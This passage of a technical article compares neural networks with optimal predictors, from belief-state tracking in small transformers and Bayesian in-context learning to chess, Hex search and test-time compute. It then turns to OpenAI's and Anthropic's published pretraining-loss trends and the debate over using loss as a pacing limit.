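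The second family had 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, mixed in training. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin but again failed on longer sequences.

The third family came from random programs in a small language with seven instructions. The ideal predictor considers every program the generator could have produced, which takes far too much computation, so the team used an upper bound on its loss. For example, if the generator produces a certain program with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, the ideal predictor loses at most 40 bits in total on that program's output. All the networks had a lower loss than the bound, without seeing the programs. However, many programs can print the same output, so the ideal predictor's loss may also be far below the bound, and we don't know how close the networks came to it.

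With no limit on the programs' length or running time, the ideal becomes Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight and cannot be computed. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that in-context learning in large language models could be seen as a rough approximation of it. We can infer little from this about how good those models are. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical chapter on the theory, questions whether the theory can serve as an ideal for machine learning.

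### A process with three hidden states

A low loss does not show how a network makes its predictions. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of small transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces a visible token at each step.

Their main example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then produces its own token (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

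An optimal predictor keeps track of a belief, meaning a probability for each state. At the start each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, the belief becomes 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. To take in a second token, the predictor first allows for the state's possible move. State 1 now has a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and each of the others has 0.11375. If the second token is B, the predictor multiplies these numbers by the probability of B in each state:

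- state 1: 0.7725 × 0.075 = 0.0579
- state 2: 0.11375 × 0.85 = 0.0967
- state 3: 0.11375 × 0.075 = 0.0085

Dividing by their sum, 0.1632, gives the new belief.

| Tokens so far | Belief in states 1, 2 and 3 | Best prediction for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.674, 0.163, 0.163 |
| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.756, 0.122, 0.122 |
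| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.348, 0.504, 0.148 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 and recorded its internal activations, which are lists of 64 numbers. A simple linear map from these activations to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal closely. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs still worked on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map no longer reproduced the fractal. The map became more accurate during training as the transformer's loss approached the optimum.

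For a second process, the optimal predictor has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later tokens. The transformer also represented these states differently from one another, although the information was spread over several layers.

Shai and colleagues note that they found the beliefs but did not test whether the network computes them by Bayesian updating. The task is very easy for a network of this size. The transformer has about 140,000 parameters, so it uses about 280,000 FLOPs per token, while directly updating the belief and predicting the next token takes about 20. The transformer's loss is close to the optimum for its inference budget, but a program could do just as well with less than a ten-thousandth of that budget.

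### A shortcut in the attention layer

Exact updating processes tokens in order because each new belief depends on the previous one, whereas attention handles all earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how single-layer transformers deal with this mismatch.

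They found that the attention layer starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only evidence. Corrections from older tokens count for less. In one of their versions of Mess3, the state stays the same with probability 0.7, moves to each other state with probability 0.15, and produces its own token 60% of the time. Each correction then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55 per step. The two methods give these beliefs in state 1:

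| Tokens so far | Exact updating | Adding separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A, A, A | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| a long run of A | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The additive method becomes overconfident because it counts every A in full, even when earlier As had already made another A likely. In Shai's version of Mess3, where tokens are stronger evidence, the method would give state 1 an impossible probability of 1.29 after two As. Piotrowski and colleagues report that the additive formula describes the attention layer well when a state produces its own token 20 to 60% of the time, and gradually less well outside that range.

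The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, corrects most of the distortion. The final activations closely match the exact beliefs.

The attention layer itself sometimes limits prediction. If the state moves to each of the others with a probability above 1/3, seeing an A makes state 1 less likely than average one step later and more likely two steps later. The corrections should therefore alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. A transformer with one attention head (a unit that computes one set of attention weights) predicted worse on such processes, and adding a second head fixed the problem. Researchers can identify this kind of limitation on such a small task because they know the exact answer.

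### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A model that fully minimises its training loss must behave like the Bayesian predictor for its training distribution. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that transformers can learn a different predictor.

Each sequence in the experiments contains 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and a target. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the transformer has to infer the eight weights from the examples. During training, the weights come from a fixed list of tasks. The optimal predictor for this data compares the examples with every task on the list and averages the tasks according to how well they fit. If the weights instead came from a normal distribution, the optimal method would be ridge regression, which fits the weights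 directly and pulls them towards zero.

With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformer matched the list-based predictor. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression. Beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences moved it closer to ridge regression, although the list-based predictor has a lower training loss. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, and training that transformer four times as long did not change the threshold.

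A shortage of inference compute does not explain this. For 32,768 tasks, the list-based method stores about 262,000 numbers and needs roughly 0.7 million FLOPs per prediction, plus one exponential for each task. By the usual rules of thumb, the transformer has 1.6 million parameters and uses over 3 million FLOPs per token. The list-based method is better on the training distribution and fits within the transformer's budget, so the transformer is not bounded-optimal for that distribution. However, the transformer does much better than the list-based method on new tasks, which is usually what a developer wants.

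No one can write down the Bayesian predictor for a large language model's training data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead tested the martingale property, which any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a coin has landed heads 35 times in 50 tosses. A Bayesian who initially considered every possible bias of the coin equally likely gives the next toss a 36/52 chance of heads, or 0.692. If she imagines further tosses drawn from her own predictions, her predictions after those tosses must still average 0.692, because imagined tosses contain no new information.

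Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 real tosses, most of the models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were common when they generated 100 more. The models also failed in experiments with normally distributed numbers and with simulated patients described in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which extends their approach, notes that this evidence comes from several synthetic and toy tasks. The models tested are also several generations old.

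A model can violate the martingale property and still have little avoidable loss. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that such violations rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but that a model's total loss can stay close to the Bayesian loss if its individual predictions are close to the Bayesian ones. In the coin example, a model that drifts from 0.69 to 0.71 fails the martingale test if the sample is large enough, but the drift adds only about 0.001 nats per toss to its loss.

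Newer experiments again compare small transformers with optimal predictors that are known exactly. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) introduces "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks that a model cannot solve by memorising and for which a formula gives the Bayesian answer. In one task, the model has to learn a new one-to-one mapping between symbols in every sequence. The experimenters compare the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, with that of the Bayesian prediction.

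*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) makes the task harder by having the model infer both the class of rule and the rule itself. For some classes, including multiplication by a constant, the average error in entropy fell to between 0.009 and 0.12 bits. For others, including higher-degree polynomials, it stayed between 1.05 and 1.28 bits from the first evaluation onwards. Rotations were among the low-error classes when the tokens were integers but not when they were opaque symbols, so the way a task is written can determine whether a transformer learns it almost perfectly or hardly at all.

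A model can also match the optimal predictor's entropy without matching its predictions. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.1 when the correct probability is 0.9, its entropy is right, but it loses an extra 2.5 bits per toss.

### Large errors in rare cases

A model with nearly optimal average loss can still be far from optimal on particular kinds of sequence. Li and Teng (2026) worked out how far in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They assume that sources occur with known probabilities w, and that a model's total loss on a sequence is on average at most η bits above that of the optimal Bayesian mixture.

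For a source with probability w, the mixture's total squared prediction error is at most proportional to log(1/w). The model's error can be larger by an amount proportional to η/w, and Li and Teng prove that no better general guarantee is possible. The extra error averaged over all sources is only proportional to η.

The proof uses a model that is optimal except after a rare opening. Suppose that one sequence in a million has this opening and that the source is deterministic after it. If the model assigns probability 1/2 to each of the next 1,000 bits, its average loss rises by at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.001 bits per sequence. On the sequences with the rare opening, it incurs 1,000 bits of avoidable loss.

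This is a worst case, and real models may spread their errors more evenly. Li and Teng also cover the intermediate case where a model is used on a different mixture of sources. If no source becomes more than C times as common as in training, the bound on the average error grows with log C + Cη. A small training gap is therefore reassuring about data that resemble the training data, but much less so about a task that was rare in training.

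### Chess without search

Chess has a perfect strategy in principle, but no one knows it, so researchers use engines such as Stockfish as a very strong reference. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of Stockfish's ability a transformer could learn without searching through future moves.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion examples. It trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the transformer once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value.

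| Player | Elo rating in the team's tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move considered | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is on a different scale from the tournament ratings. In the tournament, the transformer was rated 412 points below the Stockfish setting that produced its training data, so by the standard Elo formula it would score about 9% of the points in a match between them. That setting is itself well short of perfect, since Stockfish gained another 224 points when it could divide about the same total thinking time freely among the moves.

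Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether closing the gap would take a larger transformer or a different design. The number of parameters is not the only limit, since among small transformers of equal size, those with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and those with 16 layers solved 81.3%.

Ruoss and colleagues' transformer was not the best program for its inference budget. They acknowledge that versions of Leela Chess Zero's transformer of comparable size, which *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes as adapted to chess, play better with fewer FLOPs. A later Leela network, BT4, also plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), and it chooses each move in a single forward pass.

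Some of the transformer's mistakes came from its training target. The team gave every position with a forced win the same value, 100%, so a win in three moves looked no better than a win in five. In winning positions, the transformer sometimes switched between plans, which prolonged the game and occasionally led to a draw or a loss. To prevent this, the team let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win. The published ratings therefore include a little help from Stockfish. A lower loss would not have fixed the problem, because even a perfect predictor of the target would rate quick and slow wins equally.

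### From designed sources to natural text

The small transformers that came closest to the optimum were trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. Grau-Moya's networks were each trained on about 16 billion symbols. The largest transformer has roughly 5 million parameters by the usual estimate, so it had over 3,000 symbols per parameter. Shai's transformer had about 4,500. These results are therefore evidence about heavily overtrained models, not compute-optimal ones.

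The networks also have plenty of spare capacity for these tasks. Tracking Mess3 takes three numbers, and the transformer has 64 at each position. Shai and colleagues expect that exact beliefs about natural language, or even a realistic board game, would need more numbers than a transformer can hold, so it would have to compress them. Near-perfect results on Mess3 are not evidence of how well a transformer would do this.

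The results may still carry over to natural text, because larger networks did better on all three of Grau-Moya's families and the same networks could handle many different sources. If natural text were mostly a mixture of patterns like these, a large, well-trained transformer might predict it almost as well as any program with the same budget.

But transformers learned nothing on one of the designed sources, the cellular automaton Rule 30, which a short program can predict perfectly. No one knows how much of the remaining loss on natural text comes from patterns that transformers learn easily, like Mess3, and how much from patterns that they miss completely, like Rule 30.

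## Experiments that spend more computation on each answer

The comparisons so far have mostly set the inference budget at about 2N FLOPs per token, so a model's size determined how much computation each prediction used. Size now determines this less closely, because developers have models generate many answers and keep one, search through possible continuations, or write out their reasoning before they answer. Other methods change the computation per token. A mixture of experts uses only part of its weights for each token, and a looped transformer runs the same layers several times.

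The table gives approximate costs for an answer of T tokens, leaving out attention, the prompt and the work of choosing among answers.

| Method | FLOPs per token | FLOPs per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, one direct answer | 2N | 2NT |
| k answers, one of them kept | 2N | 2NTk |
| W tokens of reasoning before the answer | 2N | 2N(T + W) |
| Mixture of experts with N_a active parameters | 2N_a | 2N_a T |
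| All layers run r times | 2Nr | 2NTr |

Sampling and written reasoning increase the computation per answer but not per token, so any comparison with the best predictor has to specify whether the budget is per token or per answer. Looped layers increase both without adding parameters. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If the report is right, Astra uses more computation per token than its parameter count suggests.

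### Search on small Hex boards

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones chose Hex because its size and complexity are easy to vary and it is easy to run fast on a graphics processor. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could measure how far an agent was from perfect play.

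Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself while a tree search improves its moves. The search explores possible future positions, called nodes, and exploring more nodes takes more computation per move. The best agents were level with MoHex over 128 games. On a scale where perfect play is 0 Elo, an agent on the 9×9 board could reach −50 Elo, enough to score about 43% against a perfect player, after three hours of training on one graphics card. Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo.

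All these agents searched 64 nodes per move. Jones then took networks trained for the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes without changing their weights. Larger searches made the agents substantially stronger. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalysed one of these networks, a small one with two layers of 128 neurons, and gives its compute as about 4.12 million FLOPs per node. A move therefore uses about 4 million FLOPs with a 1-node search and 2.1 billion with a 512-node search.

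Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute can replace about a 15-fold increase in play-time compute with no loss of strength. The relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales and holds until the search is down to a single node. At this rate, replacing a 64-node search with a single node takes about 34 times the training compute. Searching 512 nodes instead of 64 reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about six.

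Jones was surprised that training compute and play-time compute could so easily replace each other, because he had thought that improving play took much less compute during a game than during training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to improve play over all of them.

A network's distance from perfect play therefore depends on the size of the search, so a test at 64 nodes doesn't measure how well the same network would play at 512. The exchange rate also gives a lower bound on inefficiency. If an agent reaches some rating with 64 nodes, an agent with ten times the training compute can reach it with a fifteenth of the play-time compute. The first agent therefore uses at least 15 times as much computation per move as that rating requires, even if it made the best possible use of its training budget.

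The rate comes from one simple game, Hex, and even there the training compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column.

### Repeated attempts by language models

Snell and colleagues (2024) published one of the first systematic studies of the same question for language models, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They examined two ways of using extra computation on a prompt. One was to search among candidate solutions using a verifier, a second model that scores the steps of each solution. The other was to change what the model is likely to write, for example by having it revise earlier attempts.

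The best approach depended heavily on the prompt's difficulty, so Snell and colleagues chose the method and the amount of computation separately for each prompt. On their tasks, with the model size unchanged, this strategy used computation more than four times as efficiently as best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

Giving hard questions more attempts than easy ones can raise the share of questions solved. Suppose that half of all questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, that half are hard, with a 10% chance, and that a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. Four attempts at every question solve 67% of them. Two attempts at each easy question and six at each hard one take the same total computation and solve 73%.

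Snell and colleagues also found that a small model with extra test-time compute can outperform a model 14 times its size at matched FLOPs, on problems that the small model already solves some of the time. How much extra computation "matched" allows depends on whether training counts. If only the answer counts, the small model gets 14 attempts for each answer from the large one. Now suppose that training counts too, that both models trained on D tokens, and that the large one will generate R tokens over its lifetime. For a large model M times the size of the small one, setting the two totals equal gives:

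computation per answer for the small model, as a multiple of one direct answer = M + 3(D/R)(M − 1)

Suppose the large model has 14 times as many parameters as the small one (M = 14) and generates as many tokens over its lifetime as it was trained on (R = D). For the same total compute, the small model can then make 53 attempts at each question. If the large model generates only a tenth as many tokens, the small model can make 404 attempts, because the compute it saved on training is spread over fewer answers. A small model could therefore do better than a large one when the budget covers both training and inference, even if it does worse when both get the same compute per answer.

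Later work uses "compute-optimal" for the best way of running a model that already exists. *SETS* (2025), which introduces a method that combines sampling with self-checking and self-correction, defines the best setting θ\* for a budget C as

θ\*(C) = argmax over θ in Θ of M(θ), subject to H(θ) ≤ C

Here M is a measure of performance such as accuracy, and H is the average computation per input, for example the average number of output tokens. The model and dataset are fixed, and Θ contains only the candidate settings of one method. The best of these settings could still be far worse than the best program for the same per-answer budget.

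The best method can also change when the budget is measured in seconds. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a standard set of mathematics problems. They compared one long chain of reasoning, of up to 8,192 tokens, with a majority vote among several chains of fixed length. For a given number of tokens, the single long chain was more accurate. But a chip must generate one chain's tokens in order, while it can work on separate chains at once, so the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) argues more broadly that most test-time methods optimise computation and neglect the performance of the whole system.

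### Choosing the model and the number of attempts together

A developer who plans to sample many answers to each question may want to train a smaller model for longer. In the lifetime-compute objective of Sardana and colleagues, making k attempts per question multiplies the number of generated tokens by k, which favours such a model. However, a weaker model may need more attempts to succeed, so the developer has to choose the model and k together.

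The refitted loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues allows a rough calculation. It assumes that a correct answer contains 20 tokens that the question fully determines, and that a model's loss on each of them equals its average reducible loss, r. The model then has a probability of e^(−20r) of getting all 20 right in one attempt. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that a perfect checker recognises a correct answer.

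Every model in the table has Chinchilla's training budget and uses the same computation on each question, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model to make ten attempts. The last column repeats the calculation for answers with 50 such tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss in nats | One attempt succeeds (20 tokens) | Attempts | At least one succeeds (20 tokens) | At least one succeeds (50 tokens) |
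|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 4.4% | 10 | 36% | 0.40% |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.162 | 3.9% | 20 | 55% | 0.60% |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.177 | 2.9% | 40 | 69% | 0.56% |
| 8.75 billion | 11.2 trillion | 0.203 | 1.7% | 80 | 75% | 0.31% |
| 4.4 billion | 22.4 trillion | 0.241 | 0.8% | 160 | 73% | 0.09% |

The 70-billion-parameter model has the lowest loss and is the most likely to succeed in a single attempt. For the shorter answers, the 8.75-billion-parameter model does best overall, although it predicts text noticeably worse. It was trained on 1,280 tokens per parameter, about 64 times Chinchilla's ratio. For the longer answers, the best model in the table has 35 billion parameters.

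The general pattern follows from the formula. When success in one attempt is unlikely, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance per attempt. At a fixed cost per question, the number of attempts is proportional to 1/N. If s is the number of tokens that must be right, the best N minimises ln N + s × r. With ND fixed by the training budget, the minimum is where

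α × capacity gap − β × training gap = 1/s

As s grows, the right-hand side goes to zero and the condition becomes the earlier Chinchilla condition. Heavy sampling therefore favours small, heavily trained models most on questions with short answers. On questions with long answers, where each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, the best model is close to the ordinary compute-optimal one.

Two of the assumptions, a perfect checker and independent attempts, favor small models. Perfect checkers exist for some tasks, such as formal proofs, but not for most questions. A majority vote can't replace one, because it fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one, however many attempts the model makes. Real attempts are also not independent, since a model that never learned a necessary fact may fail on the eightieth attempt for the same reason it failed on the first.

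### Two models with the same pretraining loss

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but very different scores on capability tests. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Developers produce such models by using reinforcement learning after pretraining to reward good outputs, such as correct solutions.

The comparison appears in an article by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, the lead author of the 2020 scaling study, who also suggested the exchange-rate measurement to Jones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for using loss to compare progress between developers, and had published OpenAI's own figures. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these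 numbers:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses come from OpenAI's series, which uses a fixed set of unseen text from the company's own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Each loss is for a base model before reinforcement learning, so 0.902 is not the loss of the finished o3.

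The capability scores are on an index that oaoage labels AECI. They are close but not identical to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's page gives o1 a score of 142.67 and o3 a score of 147.06, with a 90% interval for o3 of 145.34 to 148.51. The 149 is therefore not Epoch AI's figure and is slightly above the interval.

o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o is large on either index. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. If points on the two indices are about the same size, that lead equals a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, or almost four years at the slower one. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 even though its base model is clearly better.

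Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises doubts about the loss series because the set of unseen text is small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both models compared here came after that change, so it should matter less for them. The small set of text is a good reason to ignore the 0.002 difference between their losses.

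### Better weights or longer answers

The 22 points reflect both the changes reinforcement learning made to the model's weights and o3's use of many more tokens per answer. Separating these effects would require scoring each model with both short and long answers, but the published comparison includes only GPT-4o with its usual short answers and o3 with its long ones. Jones could separate the effects in Hex because he varied the search while keeping the weights fixed.

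*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning but does not separate out the effect of longer answers. Three Anthropic models provide a little evidence about that effect. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140. Only 3.7 has an extended reasoning mode, so the 3-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 must have come from something else. The 7-point gain from 3.6 to 3.7 could reflect longer reasoning, better training or both.

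Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning both arrived at about that time, so the timing can't separate their effects.

Open-weight models show the same pattern as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Ivanov estimated how quickly open-weight reasoning models improve when the loss of their base models stays constant. With loss held constant, their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores among open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models, and the estimate combines the effects of everything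 that happens after pretraining.

Since early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen much faster than before, but neither ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a more specific explanation, which Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed in a note of 5 December 2026. They suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Progress in this skill could raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves, and slower progress could keep an improvement in loss from showing in the scores.

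METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. The hypothesis fits the scores of GPT-4o and o3, but the same scores could arise if reinforcement learning had improved answers of every length equally. Testing each model at several fixed answer lengths would distinguish the two explanations. If METR's is right, o3's lead should grow as the answers get longer.

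Extra reasoning does not seem to help with the original task of predicting text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises Pachocki as saying that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. More computation should in principle make some tokens easier to predict, such as the result of a long calculation. However, current reasoning models learn to solve problems, and their training does little to teach them to reason towards the next token of an arbitrary document.

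Whether GPT-4o falls short of the bounded optimum depends on how the budget is defined. If the budget is per token and performance is measured by loss, the comparison reveals no shortfall, because o3's base model predicts text no better than GPT-4o. If the budget is per answer and large enough for o3's reasoning, GPT-4o falls short, because its short replies leave most of the budget unused and o3 is a better program that fits within it. If the budget covers only a short reply, o3 may have little or no advantage.

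How a developer divides the training budget between parameters (N) and training tokens (D) doesn't affect how well the model uses a thousand extra tokens when answering a question. The Chinchilla objective measures only loss per token, so a base model can be exactly compute-optimal and still use a per-answer budget badly.

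## What the record of released models shows

Developers rarely publish the losses of their commercial models, so most of the evidence so far has come from experiments and models with published weights. In November 2026, Pachocki released the losses of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. He wants developers to agree on limits to loss and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The series is also relevant to optimality, because real programs have reached every loss in it.

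### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

On OpenAI's fixed set of unseen internal code, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news. A more recent model, with a loss of about 0.76, began producing major results in mathematics. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the geometric mean probability of the actual next token by 16%.

Loss fell unevenly across OpenAI's releases. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4, yet Don't Worry About the Vase points out that their losses differ very little. In those years OpenAI improved its models almost entirely through post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, but it was also a larger model. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and they fell substantially between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

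### The unknown floor

No one knows the entropy of OpenAI's test code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this "unknown floor" among four problems that Pachocki himself raises. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), he is concerned because a tiny reduction in loss near the floor could bring a very large gain in ability.

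The floor also determines how much of GPT-4's reducible loss the later model removed, so the table includes several possible floors. The last column gives the increase in training compute that would produce the same fall in loss with an unchanged recipe. It is calculated from the refitted Chinchilla formula, in which the reducible loss of compute-optimal models is proportional to C^−0.178. The exponent comes from a different kind of text, so these figures are only illustrations.

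| Assumed floor in nats | GPT-4's reducible loss | Share removed by the 0.76 model | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 16% | 2.7 × |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 25% | 4.9 × |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 37% | 13 × |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 48% | 41 × |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 58% | 120 × |

The same fall of 0.15 nats could therefore be a modest step or more than half the way to perfect prediction. Inferring the floor from OpenAI's compute would not be reliable either. If loss declines as slowly as Videau and colleagues' coupled fits imply, a floor of zero would correspond to a 6- to 13-fold increase in compute instead of a 2.7-fold increase.

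Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70, so he presumably thinks the floor is lower than that. A further drop from 0.76 to 0.74 would remove 18% of the remaining reducible loss if the floor were 0.65, but only 4% if it were 0.3.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that the acceleration ranges from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how METR fits the trend. The slow period is hard to describe with a single line because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 nats, almost four years of decline at the slow rate, and a long plateau followed.

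If training compute grows by the same factor every year and the recipe stays the same, the reducible loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so it falls by fewer nats each year. A sharp acceleration must come from much faster growth in compute, better methods or data, or a problem with the measurements.

AI may be one source of better methods. According to 杨, Pachocki says that AI already contributes design ideas for pretraining algorithms, but that an avalanche of such advances might come in 2027 at the earliest. The break came before that, in early 2026. We cannot tell from a list of losses and dates how much of the work AI did.

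Another explanation is that several years of postponed improvements arrived together. Raschka recalls that reinforcement learning for reasoning got most of the attention while pretraining continued as "boring" work. The fall to 0.76 has averaged about 0.04 nats a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, twice METR's slow rate but only a quarter of the fast one. If OpenAI was catching up, the fast rate should not last.

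The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is a weaker explanation. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for it, but an uncorrected change would probably hide progress, because the new vocabulary is about twice as large and a larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens. If a file with a total loss of 910 nats takes 1,000 tokens with the old vocabulary and 950 with the new one, the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96, although the model has predicted the file equally well. The change also came in 2024, so a tokenizer could explain a break in 2026 only if OpenAI changed it again, which it has not mentioned doing.

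The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Random variation between texts matters less than usual, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually difficult file raises all the losses together. A bias in the type of text is more of a concern, because if OpenAI put more code into its later training data, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on other text. Ivanov found that the losses of open-weight models on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlate strongly, which makes this explanation less likely, though he had no access to OpenAI's models.

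Better evidence that the acceleration is real comes from a second developer, Anthropic, whose loss curve Kaplan published on 4 December. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, not the levels, as oaoage explains. METR then updated its analysis to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That difference is consistent with OpenAI catching up. Anthropic's curve also makes it less likely that a fault in OpenAI's test set explains the whole acceleration, although both companies measure loss on code.

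Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has three objections to using it as a limit. It doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change it by organising training or formatting the test differently. A limit on loss would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The first two objections apply equally to using loss to measure how close a model is to optimal.

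### What the fall says about GPT-4

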